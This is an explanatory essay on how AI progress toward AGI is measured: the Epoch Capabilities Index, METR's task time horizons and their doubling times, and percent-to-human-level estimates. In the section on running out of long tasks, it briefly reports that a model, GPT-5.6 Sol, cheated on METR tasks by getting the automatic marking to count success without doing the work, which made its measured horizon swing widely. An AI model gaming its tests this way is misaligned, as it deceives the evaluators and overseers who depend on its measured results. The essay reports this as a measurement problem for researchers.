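With a slope of 1, equal gains in capability have very unequal effects on the score:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
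| --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

The step from −2 to 0 adds 38 percentage points, while the step from 2 to 4 adds only 10. Raw percentages therefore make progress look too fast in the middle of a benchmark's range and too slow at both ends.

The slope also matters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. The steep slope may partly explain why scores on the first ARC-AGI test stayed low for years and then shot up.

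Researchers have to work out the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, and a new model scores 50% on the hard one. A third model has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its capability must be 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one, even though they have no test in common.

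Real scores are noisier, and the slopes differ, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used no release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time, and they could then use the results to estimate algorithmic progress.

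Scores across the scale are comparable only if enough models have taken tests from different parts of it. Anthropic has its own version of the index, made up mostly of internal benchmarks. METR used this version in a November 2026 assessment of the company, according to the website Globaia. The online reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the scores from Anthropic's version are not comparable with the public ones because the internal and public results overlap too little.

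Even with plenty of overlap, the scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

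### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

These are some of the models that held the record when they came out, with their scores in two editions of the index:

| Model | Released | Data to December 2025 | Data from September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
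| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 |

A model's score can change even when the model has not been tested again, because each new result affects the calculation of every model's score. Most changes are small, but Meta's Llama 3-70B rose from 119.1 in the older edition to 122.6 in the newer one.

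The scores are also uncertain by several points, even though they are reported with decimals. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% range of about 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5 a range of about 159 to 166. Three other models released between April and July 2026 scored within a point and a half of Fable 5, so the index cannot reliably rank the four.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The analysis covers the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to their scores, then two lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is, more precisely, an increase of 85%.

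Two joined lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because they can bend. Epoch AI therefore compared the two fits using two standard criteria that penalise extra flexibility, and both favoured the bend. When it repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, one criterion favoured the bend in 90% of them and the other in about 80%. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 90% range from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old rate. The range for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

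Ho and colleagues had found a similar speed-up, of 1.95 times, in largely the same data, so their result is not independent confirmation. When they tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. That false-alarm rate doesn't carry over directly to Epoch AI's comparison, which penalises the extra line, but it is a reason to be cautious about a bend in a series of 17 points.

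*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight types of curve to the early data for each of four measures and checked how well they predicted the rest. The measures were the index, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), a set of mathematics benchmarks, and a newer version of WeirdML. Progress sped up on the first three. Those were best predicted by separate lines for models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

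The bend came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, perhaps because the two fitted lines have to meet. Lines that meet cannot show a sudden jump, so the best fit starts to climb early. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, which use separate lines, show gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and so easy to train on. Progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

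*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ECI and METR's time horizon may share a measurement error, because benchmarks partly depend on the models they are meant to measure. People often treat the time horizon as independent support for the speed-up, since it also began to rise faster in 2024. But if both measures rely mostly on the kinds of task that reasoning models do well, for example, both would have risen faster in 2024 even if general ability had not. The WeirdML result fits this explanation, though one benchmark is not much evidence.

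Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, accepts the speed-up but thinks it may be temporary. He argues that developers had begun scaling up new training methods from a very low base, and that continuing to scale them will be much more expensive. If he is right, the pace should drop as costs rise. It had not dropped by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier.

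### How well the index predicts

The index comes closer than any single benchmark to meeting Muehlhauser's condition (a), that a measure should be regular enough to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues calculated that extending the trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress, even though reasoning models were just arriving. Astra provides a newer test. Epoch AI had fitted its line to record-setting models up to June 2026, using data from two days before Astra's release. The line gave 165.3 for the release date, with a 90% range of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 167.

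That forecast covered only three months, and the range is as wide as about seven months of progress. The series also looks smoother than it might because it includes only record-setting models, so it can never fall. The same line reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026 and 170 at the end of the year.

### No mark for AGI

The index fails condition (b) because no score on it corresponds to AGI. Epoch AI states that a value is meaningless by itself and that there is no highest possible score. Testing people on the same benchmarks would not give a sensible mark for human-level ability, because the difficulty ratings reflect what is hard for AI models, which often differs from what is hard for people. For example, if someone scored 90% on ARC-AGI but solved no FrontierMath problems, the ARC-AGI result alone would place them at about 156, above GPT-5, while the FrontierMath result would place them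 far below GPT-5.

Guessing the score that corresponds to AGI would not help much either, because the index rises linearly and so tolerates less error in the guess than an exponential measure would. At 14 points a year, every 14 points of error moves the predicted date by a year. If AGI corresponded to a score of 181, it would arrive about a year after Astra. At 237, it would arrive about five years after.

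Ho and colleagues tried to make the unit easier to understand by relating it to more familiar measures. One is the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although people who have used both models may disagree about how big that jump felt. The other is METR's time horizon, which is closely related to the index (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. This makes the scores easier to picture, but a forecaster would still need to know what time horizon amounts to AGI.

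Equal steps on the index also may not be equal gains. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This follows from the choice of a logistic curve, and a different family of curves could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The forum essay compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

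Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the faults they share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, that many of the tests are unrealistic, and that errors in some of them limit how high a model can score. The weights can also be accidental. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would about double its weight without changing any questions or answers. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that companies that release their models openly train for particular tests more aggressively than others do.

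The index also depends on a supply of hard tests. To include a model, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because results close to 0% or 100% carry little information. As benchmarks saturate, fewer useful tests remain for the strongest models. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch announcement, asked how the index would handle this, and complained that leaving out models from before 2023 hid the answer. When Epoch AI added some older models for its study of the speed-up, the rankings hardly changed, and no model moved more than five places. This suggests that the index can be extended to older models, but covering future ones will require people to keep writing tests that the best models fail and a computer can mark.

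### One factor behind the scores

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues call this assumption false, strictly speaking, but it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounts for about 81% of the variation between models on average. Some of its errors vary by model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

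Burnham examined the same pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models, then the next most important combination, and so on. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched the index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because a high value means strong coding but weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

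The first component resembles the general factor that psychologists find in people's test results. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability lies behind that factor. Godfrey Thomson replied, with an argument much like Yarkoni's, that unrelated abilities could produce it too. If people have 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 50, any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5 without any general ability. The data psychologists usually have cannot show which explanation is right, and benchmark scores cannot show this for AI.

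Release date could also produce a general factor among AI models, in a way that has no close parallel among adults taking the same tests. The index covers everything from small models of 2023 to Astra, and the later ones generally had more computing power, more data and better training methods. Similarly, height and vocabulary both increase with age among children aged three to fifteen, so a statistician who didn't know the children's ages would find a strong common factor. Burnham's suggestion that companies buy training data for every field at once would also explain a common factor in the index.

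In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the idea of an underlying intelligence. They found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily rank higher in LM Arena's user votes. They would instead measure generality directly, as a model's performance over a wide range of tasks and how it declines as the tasks get harder. Two models with the same average can differ greatly if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. Their proposal makes no claim about what causes the scores, but it still faces Muehlhauser's problem of which tasks to count.

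An experiment could be more informative than further analysis of existing scores. A developer could train one model further on mathematics alone and test whether it also improved in law and biology. If it did, release dates and purchased data could not explain those gains.

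## The length of the tasks AI can complete

METR measures AI models in hours of human work, which are easier to understand than a score of 167 on the Epoch index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

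A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person four hours, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

The measure suits a definition of AGI that the researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2023. His "one-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month of working time for the same task. Ngo thought such a system would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues used one month, or 167 working hours, as the target for their forecast. They tested models only on software and research tasks, so a one-month horizon on their tests would be a narrower achievement than Ngo's one-month AGI.

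### From tasks to a curve

METR began with 170 tasks, all marked by computer. Sixty-six of them are single steps that take a programmer seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster.

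METR timed people on the tasks. The testers worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length would be two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timed runs.

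Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fitted this curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve for its index, but it estimates a task's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases difficulty on human working time.

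Suppose a model solves 80% of its 15-minute tasks and 20% of its four-hour tasks. Those two rates are equally far from 50%, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between the two times. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 15 and 240 minutes is 60, because 60 is four times 15 and 240 is four times 60. The horizon is therefore one hour. *β* comes out at exactly 1, and the formula reduces to *p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/60):

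| Human time | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% |
| 60 minutes | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% |
| 240 minutes | 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% |

On the same curve, the model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results are less neat, so a computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that best fit all the attempts.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, because unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he asks for results at 95% or 99%, but METR says it has too few tasks to measure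 these with confidence.

His objection matters most for work in which mistakes are serious or hard to spot. But METR's human testers themselves succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) at tasks longer than a minute or so, although some may have given up on tasks they could have finished with more patience.

### From seconds to hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. The table gives later models' horizons, with METR's confidence intervals. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-tested 14 models on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The Opus 4.6 value comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026).

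| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
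| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

METR has since lowered some of the recent values, and by April 2026 Lee put GPT-5 at about three hours. The series also has gaps because METR lacks the capacity to test every release, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

The intervals are wide, but much of the error is common to all the models. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the line through them would keep roughly the same slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the growth rate more than any single horizon.

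### Why the published doubling times differ

METR and others have given doubling times of 89 days, about four months and about seven months. Much of the difference comes from the starting date:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

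The 196-day doubling time in the first row is a little over six months, which METR rounds to seven. The 2025 paper reported 207 days, before METR added that year's later models. The doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is a little over four months. The choice of doubling time matters because a horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if every four months, and 17-fold if every 89 days.

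The rest of the difference comes from changes to the tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

Time horizons have already grown faster than the seven-month doubling rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given the best model a little under four hours in March 2026, and doubling every four months would have given it nine or ten. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, although METR's tasks can barely measure a horizon that long.

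Part of the speed-up since 2024 may come from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people. Lee, for example, suggests that GPT-5's tasks are 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's because they take people 5,400 times as long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that equal multiples of human time add equal difficulty for AI. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. His model also predicted results it had not been fitted to more accurately than the model with the original assumption.

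The leading models crossed this easy stretch during 2024, which makes the post-2024 rate look faster than it would on a better scale. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the stretch, and in the nine months between its release and that of Opus 4.5 the best horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. That calculation uses only two models, each with a wide uncertainty interval.

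The times recorded for human testers are another source of error. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of testers from its own circles. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times would matter. METR treats each task's length as exact and ignores testers' failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as one tester differs from another.

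The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Witkin's complaint is therefore a good reason to doubt that GPT-5's horizon was three and a half hours, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. Stronger testers may have taken the harder tasks, which could distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Those testers would have finished faster than ordinary testers, making the longest tasks look too short and the growth too slow.

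### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take. The longest take about 30 hours.

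In the worked example above, if the model solved 40% of its four-hour tasks instead of 20%, with no change on the short ones, its horizon would rise from 60 minutes to about 128. If it solved most of the four-hour tasks, the curve would cross 50% beyond the longest task, and the crossing point would depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

Opus 4.6 was close to this point. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved its result from the 14.5 hours he remembered to something like eight or 20. For Mythos Preview, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in Faster, Please!, reports METR's caution that measurements at 16 hours are noisy. Marcus points out that the tasks would still be hard enough to measure the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. He is right, since models fall below that rate at much shorter tasks, but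 using the 80% threshold only postpones the problem.

The measured horizon also depends on how cheating is marked. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. A model cheats when it gets the automatic marking to register a success without doing the task as intended. The horizon is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

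Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Steve Newman makes the more basic objection that METR's tasks are far tidier than most work. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, he complains that readers took the 2025 paper as a forecast of AGI within five years. The paper's tasks are isolated projects with clear instructions and a definite test of success. At work, people often need background knowledge that nobody has written down, or have to negotiate with a supplier. Lee adds that goals change as a project goes on, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether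 someone did it well. He expects these complications to matter more as the tasks get longer, because a project of several months has more room for them than an afternoon's programming.

METR acknowledges these differences. Kwa and colleagues write that real tasks rarely come with automatic marking and often involve other people or AI agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability. To try to measure the effect, they scored each of the longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", with one point per feature. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

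Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of levelling off. This is METR's main reply to Newman. If the same pattern holds for other work, messiness only delays AI by a fixed number of doublings. For instance, if a model's horizon for running a marketing campaign is a tenth of its horizon for software, it will take 3.3 doublings to reach the current software horizon, or about 13 months at the four-month rate.

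The delay would keep growing, however, if models improved more slowly at messy work. Newman thinks this is quite possible, and compares it to solar panels and wind turbines becoming cheaper at different rates. METR's evidence cannot rule it out, because even the messier half of its tasks is much tidier than writing a research paper.

One of Newman's examples was that models were almost completely incapable of solving the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but by the following year the best model solved most of them. Because the puzzles have definite answers, this is stronger evidence about how fast AI can improve at a neglected kind of test than about negotiating with suppliers.

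METR also tested AI agents on real problems from its own software projects. The projects' maintainers fixed these problems 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did, and the agents' success rates fit the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. METR bases most of its horizons on the times of people who know the field but have never seen the project, so a five-hour task on the chart might take an insider an hour or less. An employer who compares AI with experienced staff should therefore expect a much shorter horizon. METR points out that new employees also need time to learn their way around. It chose one month as its target partly because new staff begin to be useful after about a month, and an AI that can work on a task for that long might pick up the same background knowledge.

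Models have done worse in tests on real work than their time horizons suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them lead its index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

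### METR's update of November 2026

METR's next update dealt with both the shortage of long tasks and the lack of untidy ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues use both time horizons and a measure called MCI, which has its own statistical model, and describe how they estimate the difficulty of tasks and time people on them.

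METR's estimates of how long tasks take people matter more than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. These tasks let METR place an upper limit on stronger models' horizons again. But if METR's estimates for the long tasks are twice the time people would need, the strongest models' horizons will also be about twice as long as they should be. The weaker models' horizons will hardly change, so the trend will look too steep.

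The update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America connects this weakness to training, because developers cannot easily reward a model for choosing a good research direction when it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

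These results support Newman and Lee's view better than the messiness scores did, because the tasks require the judgement that the earlier ones left out. They don't show how far the models have to go, because specialists in AI testing are demanding judges and many capable programmers might not produce a design they could use either. A result of zero also gives no rate of progress, so at least one more round of testing is needed to find out whether the models' judgement is improving as fast as their programming. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

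### From a length to a date

A steady doubling time lets a forecaster turn any required horizon into a date, and this is the measure's main attraction. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (spring 2027) | 24 months (early 2028) |
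| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (mid-2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months (early 2029) | 60 months (early 2031) |

Even at the slower rate, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks sooner than Kwa and colleagues expected in 2025. Their central estimate was mid-2029, though they said the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

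Muehlhauser's condition (b) requires a length that would imply AGI, and people who use the time horizon disagree about what that length is. Newman says that few jobs require planning or carrying out work over more than a month, so an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy. Marcus replies that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, required three years in its forecasts and then cut this to one.

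By the arithmetic in the table, that cut removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the faster rate or 11 months at the slower one. A forecast can therefore move by most of a year because forecasters revised the requirement, without any new result from an AI system. The choice of doubling time matters more, since it moves the one-year date by 21 months.

The required success rate matters about as much. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about an eleventh of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If a forecaster wanted 80% success and the gap stayed the same, every date in the table would be 14 months later at the faster rate and 24 months later at the slower one. Kwa and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that, even if their measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, in under a decade the trend still leads to AI that can do a large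 share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. Kwa and colleagues expect that it may not, since AI that helps with AI research could shorten it and the rising cost of computing power could lengthen it. They also note that the horizon required for AGI could be infinite, because a system as good as people at work of any length might never drop below 50% success. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. If AGI requires an infinite one, the doublings would have to come faster and faster, and a forecaster could not get the date by extending the line METR has measured.

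## Estimates of the percentage of the way to human-level ability

A percentage of the way to human-level ability reaches 100% at human level by definition, so it seems to satisfy Muehlhauser's condition (b), that some level of the measure reliably implies AGI. Neither the Epoch index nor the time horizon satisfies this condition. But somebody still has to decide how long the whole distance is and how much of it AI has covered. Some forecasters have relied on researchers' judgement for this, and others have calculated a percentage from a list of human abilities.

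### Asking researchers how far they have come

Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he knew how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up, slowing down or steady. He had earlier asked David Linden a similar question about how far along neuroscience was and how fast it was moving.

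A typical answer was 5 to 10%, at a steady pace. If 20 years bring 5%, the whole distance takes 400 years, and if they bring 10%, it takes 200. Hanson concluded that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would take even longer because it needs most of them. AI Impacts calculated a figure of 372 years from the answers he had collected by 2017. It then applied the same method to a larger survey of AI researchers from 2016:

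| Respondents | Years to human level |
| --- | --- |
| Hanson's informal survey, 2012 to 2017 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, answers about deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 |

Much of the difference seems to come from how long the respondents had been watching the field. If a researcher has seen 15% of the distance covered in five years, the whole distance would take 33 years at that rate. If the same 15% took 20 years, the total would be 133. Many of the newer researchers had known only the years after 2012, when deep learning took off. These extrapolations also assume a constant rate of progress, but 67% of respondents in the 2016 survey said that progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of those who answered Hanson's question about it.

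The straight line also implies an oddly large increase in computing power. The computation available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years that Hanson asked about. If 372 more years of progress at the same rate required computation to keep growing at that pace, it would have to rise about 10^56-fold. A more careful calculation, which separates cheaper chips from growth in the world economy, gives about 10^53. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, the largest training run would then use 10^76 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor, the highest of her six, is only 10^41 FLOP. Even the 142-year answer leads to about 10^43 FLOP.

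Hanson cannot easily dismiss the huge number by saying that computing power is not what holds AI back, because he has suggested that better hardware is what allows researchers to find better algorithms. A more plausible explanation is that later increases in computing power add more percentage points than earlier increases of the same size. Most researchers would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as well under 90% of the way to human level, although over 99% of evolutionary time had passed before chimpanzees appeared. Similarly, the Human Genome Project had completed 1% of the sequence after half of its time.

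Hanson's figure has held up badly. At the rate his acquaintances described, a typical subfield would have advanced only 3.5 to 7 percentage points between 2012 and 2026. In that time AI has matched or passed people on the standard tests of several subfields. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, note that researchers took close to 20 years to reach human level on early benchmarks for handwriting and speech, but only about two years on more recent ones for language and reasoning. A benchmark is narrower than a subfield, so this doesn't prove that any subfield has reached human level, but it is hard to reconcile with a gain of only a few percentage points. The shorter estimates from the 2016 survey point to the 2050s, so they can't be checked yet, but many people in the field already think they look late, as does Cotra's 2052 estimate.

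### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues, uses a checklist of mental abilities instead of an overall impression. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it takes the abilities on the checklist from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

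Psychologists developed this theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the resulting hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Most modern intelligence tests follow the theory, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop it, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

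Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and leave out bodily ones such as touch, smell and movement. Each ability is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, for example, they give four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system sorts cards by a rule it must infer from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost the adaptation point and half the induction points, so it scored 7 out of 10.

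| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

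Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, their weakest ability. They start each session afresh, whereas a person can remember a film a friend showed them last weekend. GPT-5 also did poorly on speed because it was slow with images, sound and the mouse. It got none of the four retrieval points for avoiding invented facts.

The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Later models cannot repeat the gain from adding these abilities. Extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives a score of 95% around September 2028, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. Reaching 95% would also require progress in long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. If that score stays at zero, a model that is perfect at everything else will reach only 90%.

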